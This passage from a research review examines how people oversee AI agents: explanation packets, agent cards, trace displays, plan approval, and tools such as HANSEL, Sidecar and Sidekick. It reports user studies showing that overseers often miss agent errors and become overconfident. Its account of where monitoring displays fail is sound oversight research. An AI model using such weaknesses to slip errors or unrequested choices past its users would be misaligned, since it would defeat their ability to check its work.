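Auditors may need to examine a run months later. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file for this purpose called a Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan with any options the agent rejected, references to the sources it used, and the inputs, outputs and errors of its tools. It also lists any safety rules the run triggered, differences in results between groups of people, and estimated energy use. Digital signatures and timestamps show who issued the packet and when. Hashes, which are short codes computed from the original files, show whether anyone has altered those files since.

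The system would release a result only if the packet had a valid signature, its hashes matched the records, the run had followed the plan closely enough, and any difference between groups was small enough. If a check failed, the system would alert a person and try to undo the agent's actions.

The teacher's ticket price could pass all four checks, because the agent did what it planned and the packet would preserve the page and the calculation. In the SWE-chat study, departing from the plan had no relation to whether developers later corrected the code, which also makes the check against the plan look doubtful. The list of rejected options is still a self-report, because software can record only the options that the agent wrote down. A signature can prove that nobody changed the list, but not that it was true.

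The proposal comes from a survey of existing research, with no working system or user study. Chaduvula and colleagues, from the same research group, later used a simpler version to organise their analysis of airline and web agents. Their version contains the explanation, the evidence behind it, and signs of whether the explanation is reliable. They did not test whether auditors or users could use a packet.

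### Agent cards

Unlike a packet, which covers one run, an agent card describes the agent itself. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) proposes an Agentic AI Card based on interviews with ten people who work on AI governance, the rules and oversight that organisations apply to their AI systems. Some of the interviewees' companies had thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training, and no reliable list of who was responsible for each agent.

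The interviewees were particularly worried about permissions. An agent often has the same access as the person who created it. One interviewee in healthcare explained that if a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, other employees can use the agent to see those records. Interviewees also worried about agents passing information to unauthorised outside agents.

The card lists the agent's owner and developer, its purpose, its inputs and outputs, the tools and other agents it uses, how independently it can act, and an assessment of its risks. It also includes evidence that the agent has access only to what it needs. For the ticket agent, the card could name the person responsible for its purchases and state whether it can pay without approval. The card would not show which price the agent used for a particular trip, so the interviewees also wanted records of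 individual runs. Some called the agent's written reasoning a "gold-mine" for debugging, although that reasoning may not match the model's computation.

Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 76% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. The survey shows that executives want such records but doesn't show whether the records work. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they recommend that governance platforms generate the cards automatically from an agent's settings and test results. The card is a preliminary prototype, and they report no test of whether it helps anyone find an agent with too much access.

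## Displays that help people check an agent's work

Auditors may want signed packets and agent cards, but the teacher has to judge one total from what the ticket agent shows on screen. Researchers have tested the usual trace of a web agent's run, and several replacements for it, by asking people whether the agent's answer is right. The better displays saved people time but did not clearly help them catch more wrong answers.

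### The trace in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, the agent from the Seattle Aquarium study, has a typical trace. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe its parts in *Magentic-UI*.

After the user types a request, the agent either asks a clarifying question or writes a plan in ordinary sentences. The user can edit the plan, and nothing runs until they accept it. Plans are short, with a median of two steps in three of the four sets of web tasks the researchers tried. The teacher's plan might read "Find the aquarium's ticket prices" and "Calculate the total".

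As the agent works, half the screen lists its actions in text, grouped under the steps of the plan. When the agent finishes a step, the software collapses its actions into a summary. The other half shows the browser live, along with saved screenshots that the user can open from icons beside the matching actions. At the end, the user gets a final answer and can expand any step or ask questions in a chat box.

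Magentic-UI also asks for approval before actions that are hard to undo. The teacher would probably see such a request before the agent paid, but they would be approving the purchase without learning how the agent had chosen the price.

Coding agents often run in a terminal, a text-only window. In *Terminal Is All You Need*, De Masi (2026) argues that this makes them easier to follow because the proposed changes, commands and approvals all appear in one readable stream. The paper has no user data, and the stream can still be too long to read.

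### Errors that people missed

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested Magentic-UI's trace and then tried to improve it. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

Participants first ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a cooking site, and do the Seattle Aquarium calculation. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together failed 1 of 9 at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

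The errors were small. In the failed pizza order, a participant had added two side dishes. The participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added, but the basket in the browser contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled through the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the page. In the aquarium task, even the three participants who noticed that the agent had estimated the youth price did not work out the right answer.

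When marking these attempts, the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. They therefore did not count the assumption that the family lived outside Washington as an error.

Participants checked the results in very different ways. One went through the code and all the screenshots, while another only glanced at the results. Several looked more closely only if something in the answer seemed wrong, which would miss a wrong price that looked plausible. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. They also wanted to do other things while the agent ran, but when they came back, some found it hard to work out what had happened.

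The failure rates depend on the agent as well as the display, because a better agent would have scrolled down. But most people missed the pizza and recipe errors even though the browser showed them.

### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three shorter displays by hand from finished runs. All three linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was still available beside them.

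The Flowchart display shows the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. For the teacher, these might be "open ticket page", "find prices" and "calculate total". Citation gives the answer and the reasons for it in a short paragraph, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots. Specification lists the requirements in the request, such as a price for 50 children and 6 adults, and ticks those the agent met. A second list contains assumptions that affected the answer, such as "The children live in New England."

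Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, imagined they had given the agent a task and come back to the result. They used each display to judge three answers, two of which were wrong. They could also say there was not enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
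| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Specification looks much better than Flowchart, but the comparison rests on few judgements. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 15 times out of 23 with Specification and 9 times out of 23 with Flowchart. Each display was also tested on different tasks, so the errors may have been easier to spot in the Specification tasks. Participants took longest with Specification and went back to the full trace most often, and this extra checking could explain some of its success.

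On average, participants ranked Specification first by preference and the full trace last. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first because of its detail.

### Why a sensible process is convincing

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can choose a good method and carry it out badly. Most people would also open the cooking site, look for appetisers with tuna and save them to a file. The agent made its mistake while scrolling, a detail that a flowchart would leave out.

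A full trace may contain evidence of a mistake, but it also lists so many routine actions that people stop reading. A shortened trace is easier to read, but it may leave out the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

Knowing the agent's process can still help people catch errors. One participant caught an error because the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether a reviewer had a child. A summary can show that a step is missing, but it is much less likely to show that the agent did a step badly. People also struggled when they saw too little of the process. Some found it hard to connect Specification's separate lists to what the agent had done.

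The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because they could see support for every criterion they could think of, and others did not open all the screenshots. People may react similarly to chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several said the answers "sounded reasonable".

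All three boxes in the flowchart would look right to the teacher, because the agent did open the ticket page, find prices and calculate a total.

### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full trace with the lists from Specification. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one for which it had not found the information, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

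Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Original trace | New display | Hedges' g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
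| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small rise in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected when they used the original trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

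The time saved is also uncertain. People caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. Across all answers, the difference was only 12 seconds.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people's confidence averaged 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so people were about as sure of their mistakes as of their correct decisions. People who feel sure have no reason to look again before paying. This result rests on 11 missed errors with each display, and the interval only just excludes zero, so it needs repeating with more people.

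The ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. In a finished product, another model would probably have to add the ticks, and it could also make mistakes. Participants also tended to check things with a clear right or wrong answer, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

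The study may also understate the difference between the displays, because many participants redid the task in their own browser, which works equally well with either display. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

### HANSEL

*HANSEL* describes a system that lets people check an agent's answer on the web pages the agent used. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applies the student filter and sorts by price, but searches in Highland Park, a different city. A link to the property website would open a blank search page. The system instead opens the page with the agent's location, filter and sorting in place, so the user can correct the location and see the new results.

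HANSEL first converts the log into a standard list of what the agent saw, its written reasoning, its actions and the web addresses. A language model receives this list with the request and the answer, and picks out the pages and passages that the answer depends on. It leaves out blocked pages and abandoned plans. The software then reopens the chosen pages, repeats the agent's clicks and searches, and outlines the important passages in red.

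Zhang and colleagues compared the pages the model chose in 96 runs with the pages they considered necessary. They considered 80% of the model's choices necessary, and the model found 86% of the necessary pages, so a user who looks only at the selected pages will sometimes miss evidence. Two annotators also judged that 84% of the highlighted passages were visible on the page and relevant to the answer.

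In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display that showed the answer and links to its sources. Both displays also listed the agent's actions. Participants had to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than saying whether the agent was right.

On tasks they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the ordinary display. The difference was statistically significant, and it was about as large when the researchers included the tasks people got wrong. People also reported less effort with HANSEL. In half of their correct HANSEL trials they never left the program, but with the ordinary display they nearly always opened a separate browser, often to repeat what the agent had done.

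Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence was much higher with HANSEL (6.05 out of 7) than without it (4.82).

HANSEL therefore makes checking faster, and the evidence for this is stronger than for the display with ticks. It may still have the same trade-off, because confidence rose much more than accuracy. The confidence figures combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether people also became surer of their mistakes. But some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were correct, and the same reasoning misled people who saw a sensible flowchart.

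One advantage of live pages over a summary is that they contain things the agent did not use. HANSEL would show the teacher the aquarium's ticket page, with the ordinary child's price close to the one the agent chose. However, the red outline would probably be around the $25.95.

Users can also learn from an empty display that they should check an answer independently. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum and answered from the model's general knowledge, so HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show.

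### Finding facts in a run

Other new displays have produced larger gains, but on a different kind of task. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's run into a set of small flowcharts with failed actions in red. When twenty people answered questions about recorded runs, they got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with ordinary logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

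*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a display that separates an agent's reasoning, actions and files. Eight people answered questions about the agent's work, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They answered 93% correctly with this display and 80% with an older dashboard, although one very low score with the dashboard accounts for some of the difference. They were also 38% faster with the new display.

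These displays help people find out what happened in a run, which is useful to a developer who already knows that something went wrong. But the teacher could correctly say which page the agent opened and what price was charged for a child, and still pay the wrong total. Colouring failed actions red would not help either, because no action failed.

### Better agents, rarer errors

Many of the agents in these tests are out of date. The comparison of Flowchart, Citation and Specification used GPT-4o, and the study with ticks used GPT-5. The agents that produced HANSEL's runs solved only about 40% of their benchmark tasks. Newer agents are much more capable, so the 10 failures in 12 aquarium attempts don't measure how often current agents fail.

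However, more reliable agents don't necessarily make people better at checking. Suppose an agent gets 98 of 100 answers right, and a person checks them all as quickly and accurately as participants in the study with ticks. At 221 seconds per answer, this would take just over six hours. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, so the person would probably find about one of the two errors. That much checking may be worthwhile for payments, but not for restaurant recommendations.

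People may also look less carefully when errors are rare, whereas at least half the answers in these experiments were wrong. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper about planning with coding agents, cites research which found that as developers reviewed more code changes written by agents, they approved more of them and left fewer comments on individual lines. The developers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have improved.

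Another reason for caution is that most of the tasks had short answers that researchers could mark as right or wrong, whereas users sometimes decide for themselves what is good enough. One participant in the recipe task was happy with five recipes even after noticing that the agent had missed the sixth. Others changed what they wanted after seeing the first results. If researchers accepted the agent's default choices in a test, they would mark the teacher's total as right, however capable the agent was.

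### Spot checks in place of full review

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never read its reasoning as it ran. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards.

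How closely developers reviewed the agent's code depended on the task. One approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would expect them to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code themselves, and whenever the agent fixed something, they had to check for unwanted changes elsewhere.

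Many therefore used shortcuts. They skimmed summaries and lists of changed functions for anything odd, or checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They also took passing tests as proof that the code worked. When they didn't know a subject well, they tended to trust the agent. One reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and released it.

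Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the six-hour example suggests why. Relying on good tests is safer than relying on the plan, because tests check what the code does and the agent may not keep to the plan. One developer said an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes "tries to go on a tangent". But even good tests help only if they cover the right behaviour and the agent runs them after its last change.

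Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, for which quick checks are more reasonable than for a run that lasts several hours. The interviews record what people said they did, so they don't show how many errors developers missed by taking shortcuts. The interviews do suggest where designers should put warnings. If developers read little besides the plan, the display could mark on it each step the agent skipped.

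## Showing the choices an agent made without being asked

The teacher's problem came from a choice the agent made that appeared in neither the request nor the plan. The agent did everything it had planned, so marking skipped steps would not have helped. An agent can point out such a choice to the user before it starts, while it works, or once it has an answer, and researchers have built and tested tools for each of these stages.

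### Many answers to one request

Statisticians call the many defensible ways to analyse the same data a "garden of forking paths". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues apply the phrase to agents. Whenever a request leaves something open, the agent has to choose one option, and the user sees only the result.

The teacher's request leaves at least three yes-or-no questions open: whether the children live in New England, whether the adults do, and whether the trip falls on a day when the aquarium suspends its discount. The eight possible combinations of answers lead to four different totals.

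| Who gets the discount | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Children and adults | $1,507.20 |
| Children only | $1,537.20 |
| Adults only | $1,757.20 |
| Nobody | $1,787.20 |

Every total is a valid answer to the request, and only the teacher can tell which one applies. Three open questions are manageable, but ten with two possible answers each would have 1,024 combinations. Most of an agent's choices also make no difference to the user. On a summer Saturday, for example, it doesn't matter where anyone lives. A useful tool has to pick out the few choices that do matter.

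An agent could make fewer wrong guesses by building a profile of its user over time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that such a profile will always be incomplete and may intrude on privacy. An agent that knew the school's address would usually guess residency correctly, but it might not know that a visiting class from another state was coming along.

### Approving a plan

Many agents show a plan and wait for approval. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps by having 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulation with no real money. One group could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, a second could approve or change each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

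Three of the six plans had flaws. The plan for exchanging currency, for instance, put two transactions into one step, and the agent skipped one of them because it carried out only one action per step. The table shows how often the final result was correct in three of the tasks and overall.

| Task | Neither | Approved actions | Edited plan | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
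| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plans fixed a few of the currency exchanges but made the three correct plans worse. Experts had scored those three 5 out of 5, and their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. People could catch this only by checking the agent's actions.

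The researchers also asked whether people trusted each plan, and counted the answer as calibrated if they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, about 50% of answers were calibrated, whether or not people could edit the plans. Someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%, because half the plans were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, the share who trusted a flawed plan ranged from 79% to 97%, depending on the plan. The researchers think the plans' neat, logical layout made them convincing. Getting involved also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

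The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date, but people may still be as willing to trust a tidy plan. The study also shows that an agent can have a good plan and still get the wrong result, which applies to better agents too. When the agent had a top-scoring plan, about a third of its results were still wrong, and in nearly half of those it had filled in a wrong value, such as a date or an amount. The teacher's agent also had a sensible plan, "find the child price", but put in a number that did not fit.

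However, participants worked on tasks that the researchers had written, each with one correct result, so they had no personal circumstances to consider. The experiment shows that people are poor at checking a plan against a request, but it did not test whether a plan reminds them of something they forgot to mention.

*Waypoint* cites HULA, a coding system that requires engineers to approve a list of planned file changes before it writes any code. In real use, engineers approved 82% of its plans, which could mean that the plans were good or that the engineers barely read them. *Waypoint* also notes that a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. A plan that read "Find the child price (I will assume the children are New England residents)" would be much more useful to the teacher.

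### Supervising the agent's actions

Plans may still prevent some mistakes. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the problematic actions that did occur. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

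Participants' comments suggest that whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. An agent about to pay looks risky, but the teacher would have had no reason to step in when the agent typed $25.95 into a calculation.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both describe "approval fatigue", in which people get used to frequent approval requests and start accepting them without looking. The Consensus also describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can either ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so that the person can change the details of an action before it goes ahead. A form that read "Visitors: New England residents" would give the teacher something to correct, whereas "Buy 56 tickets?" would not. But the form can only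 include details that its designer thought of.

### Asking questions first

The agent could instead ask the user. Users can answer a question such as "Do the children live in New England?" in a few seconds, without knowing how the agent works. Sun and colleagues mention two recent projects, Ambig-SWE and Ask or Assume, that study how coding agents find gaps in their instructions and ask about them. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed sometimes clarified the task themselves, by drafting the plan with the agent or giving it part of the solution so that it would start in the right direction.

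Asking questions at the start has two weaknesses. Some questions may only come up during the task, such as whether the user qualifies for a resident discount, which becomes relevant once the agent has opened the ticket page. The agent could ask then, but the user would have to be available. People also don't always know what they want until they see the options. Someone planning a holiday may say that price matters most, and then happily pay $20 more for a hotel on the beach.

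Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show users the alternatives at the end, mainly because they consider it "untenable" for an agent to interrupt users over every decision it wasn't asked to make.

### Sidecar

Users could also notice a choice by watching the agent work, but many don't. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permission to act, several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up reading it because there was too much of it. One felt that following it closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

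In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily about what they do during the minute or two that an agent often takes. Ten often watched the agent in case it went wrong, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow, and watching it felt like a waste of time. Eleven had switched to other work, and seven to their phones or social media. The participants wanted something useful to do while they waited, as long as it was easy to ignore.

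The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent in the same browser tab. It collects the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning, and the code or video frames produced so far. A small, fast language model uses this material to write two kinds of suggestion. Decision cards name choices the agent made that the user's prompt did not specify. Explore cards suggest directions the user might want to take next. Both kinds of card link to the evidence behind them.

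Suppose someone asks for a web app to organise a potluck dinner. A decision card might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes to prepare, along with the code. An explore card might suggest keeping track of allergies. The user can discuss either card in the side chat and prepare an instruction for the agent, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work by itself. In early versions, whole cards appeared and disappeared while the user waited, which drew too much attention, so the researchers reduced them to short lines below the chat.

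Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without, and rated both experiences from 1 to 7. Half made short promotional videos and half built web apps. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without, but participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it.

| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
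| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |

The differences in attention, alternatives and mental demand remained significant after Pu and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they asked. The difference in noticing unrequested choices was not significant even before the correction. This result matters most for the teacher, and it is disappointing because decision cards are meant to point out those choices. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Participants also rated themselves fairly high on noticing these choices without Sidecar, perhaps because they didn't know about the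 ones they had overlooked.

The interviews were more encouraging. Six participants described discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different one, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared. But the researchers did not count how many unwanted choices each person caught or missed, so they can't say how often people catch them.

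Participants spent some of the extra effort thinking usefully about the task and some working out what the suggestions meant. One was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but felt caught in a loop because following up each suggestion brought a new one. A designer with no coding background saw cards about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent. She would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font.

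Sidecar combines a chat, decision cards and explore cards, and the study tested them only together. The drop in wandering attention may come mostly from having something to chat with. Five participants also said novelty was part of the appeal.

### Sidekick

Other users want to do something else while the agent works. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives them a small window that stays on top of their other work and shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour. After each action, a model that can interpret images compares screenshots from before and after, and judges whether the action worked. The window is green when things are going well, yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, at which point the software pauses the agent. When the user comes back, Sidekick replays what the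 agent did with a spoken commentary.

Thirty people did arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to make two random mistakes in each column of 16 scores. An average of 1.31 errors remained with the Sidekick display, compared with 2.51 with an ordinary chat window and 2.32 with a small text-only window. People didn't check on the agent more often with Sidekick, and their workload was about the same with all three displays. Their total score across both tasks was higher with Sidekick than with the chat window (163 against 148), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

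Chang and colleagues counted the mistakes left in the spreadsheet, which is better evidence than ratings. It is less clear which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but two isolated wrong scores would not necessarily cause more than three failed actions in a row, so the window may often have stayed green. The replays and thumbnails may have helped more than the colours.

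The planted mistakes would also have been mistakes for any user, since anyone could compare the spreadsheet with the original scores. Sidekick checks whether an action did what the agent or user intended. Every action in the aquarium run did, so the teacher would have seen green throughout and might have felt more confident. One participant said the text-only window, whose colour never changed, "made it seem everything was fine".

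### Agentic Path Maps

An agent can also finish its work and then show the user what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this display an Agentic Path Map. For the teacher, it could be as simple as the table of four totals with the agent's choice highlighted. The teacher would have to see it before the agent paid, because the tickets can't be refunded afterward.

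Designers in other fields have been showing people several options for years, so the researchers looked there for ideas. They searched for work on topics such as decision trees and counterfactual explanations, found 2,402 papers, and narrowed them down to 56 that presented a suitable system. From these they drew up eight questions for a designer to answer:

- What are the alternatives for?
- How do the choices depend on one another?
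- Does the user or the agent generate and select them?
- When does this happen?
- How many should the display show?
- What explanation should go with them?
- How should the display arrange them?
- What can the user do with them?

In the aquarium example, the second question matters because residency is irrelevant when the discount is suspended. A designer could ask about the date first and hide the other choices if they don't affect the price. The list helps designers notice their options, but it doesn't show which ones work best.

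The researchers tested one of the eight, how many alternatives to show, with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses based on experts' choices, some of which gave results in opposite directions.

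Participants saw a single extreme result for one question and several results for the other, either all nine or only the lowest, middle and highest. The several results appeared in a grid with one column per analysis. Each column had the result at the top, and filled boxes in the rows below marked the choices used in that analysis, such as the statistical model.

The table shows how the outcomes changed. Brackets give the range of plausible values for each difference, and the load scales run from 1 to 9.

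| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine analyses compared with three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of advice | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Review time, seconds | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (−64 to 115) |
| Intrinsic load (difficulty of the task) | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Extraneous load (difficulty of the display) | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
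| Germane load (productive effort) | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

People gave an extreme result less weight when they saw it among other results. A drop of 0.28 in weight of advice means that someone whose first estimate was 40 points away from the result would move about 11 points less towards it. People also spent over two minutes longer on the display and found the task harder. The evidence that this extra effort was productive is weak, because the range for germane load (the effort that goes into understanding) includes zero.

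Few participants thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change, such as a different statistical model, and another ten said vaguely that they would adjust something. This supports the case for path maps, because a teacher who doesn't think of residency is unlikely to ask for the price without the discount.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that showing a few alternatives may be a good compromise between understanding and effort. That is plausible, but every range in the comparison of three alternatives with nine includes zero, so nine could be somewhat better than three, somewhat worse or no different. They had not preregistered this comparison, and only 24 people saw each version.

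### Fewer extreme beliefs or better choices

The main result is also limited by how the researchers judged people's beliefs. No analysis was the right one, so they treated a belief near the middle of the nine results as better than one near the edge. People who saw several analyses also saw the middle result, which made it easy to move towards it, and some said they had deliberately settled on it. That would be a mistake for the teacher, because the middle of the four totals, $1,647.20, is not the price for anybody.

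The teacher needs to match an alternative to a private fact about the class, but the study's participants had no such knowledge of its topics, which included affairs and monkeys. The study therefore shows that alternatives make people rely less on the one answer an agent happened to produce, but not that people then pick the answer that is right for them. One participant chose the analysis closest to what they already believed, and a teacher with a tight budget might similarly settle on the lowest total.

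Seeing conflicting results also did little to make people less certain. The range of values they considered plausible widened by only 0.02 of the slider's length (uncertainty interval −0.02 to 0.05).

### Asking first or showing afterwards

No study here asked one group a question at the start and showed another group alternatives at the end. Pu and colleagues compared Sidecar with nothing, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared several answers with one, and He and colleagues varied how much control people had over a plan and its execution. The studies' participants, tasks and measures differed too much to rank the approaches by comparing their results.

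A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give each participant a few facts about an imaginary class, for example that ten of the children live in New York, and let them write their own request to an agent. One group would answer a question before the run, one would see a decision card during it, one would see a table of totals afterwards, and one would see only the agent's answer. The researchers would record how many people ended up with the right total, how long they took, and how many changed a correct total. Some of the facts should not affect the price, because real users don't know in advance which facts matter.

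Until someone runs such a test, the choice depends mostly on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a path map adds 138 seconds, the average increase in the statistics study, to the teacher's review, and the teacher's time is worth $30 an hour. The extra time costs $1.15 and a wrong total costs $250, so the map is worth using if it prevents a mistake more than about once in every 217 trips. A table of four prices would take much less time to review than a grid of statistical models, so the map could prevent even fewer mistakes and still be worthwhile. For a low-stakes choice, such as which of two similar sandwiches to order, the extra two minutes would be wasted.

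Asking first makes more sense when a choice affects everything that follows. If an agent builds an entire website in the wrong programming language, producing an alternative at the end takes a lot of work and may mean starting again. Showing alternatives works better when they are easy to compute, as with ticket prices, or when people need to see the options to know what they prefer.

### Finding the choices

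All of these designs need a way to identify the agent's choices, but the studies cover this step least. In the path map study, human experts worked out the alternatives beforehand. Sidecar used a language model, but Pu and colleagues did not measure how many of the agent's important decisions it missed. The monitoring models that Sun and colleagues tested had difficulty identifying such choices.

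Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accept that this will be harder for agents than it was for experts, because somebody must also check that each alternative is valid. They suggest judging a path map by its coverage, meaning how many of the valid alternatives it includes. Coverage is hard to measure for an open-ended task because nobody has a complete list of the valid alternatives.

If the agent uses one of several prices for the same ticket, a simple program could list the others from the page's text and calculate the total with each. This would have caught the teacher's problem without anyone guessing why the agent chose $25.95. It would not catch a choice that left no trace in the log, such as a decision to look only at weekday tickets.

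An incomplete map can also mislead. If the agent showed the teacher different totals for children and adults who live in New England but left out the summer-weekend rule, the teacher might correct the residency, think they had checked everything, and still arrive without enough money.

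## Whether written explanations help people catch errors

A written explanation is any text or list of steps that a user sees as the reason for an answer, including a displayed chain of thought. The ticket agent, for example, might write out its sums. These are all correct, so they would make a teacher more confident in the total, even though it may be wrong.

A written explanation can help a reader spot a mistake even if it does not match the model's computation, and a reader can still miss a mistake when it does match. Researchers have therefore tested written explanations as they would any other display, by counting the right answers people accept and the wrong answers they reject. Most of these experiments used models' answers to exam questions and puzzles, not agents' runs.

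### Explanations that readers cannot check

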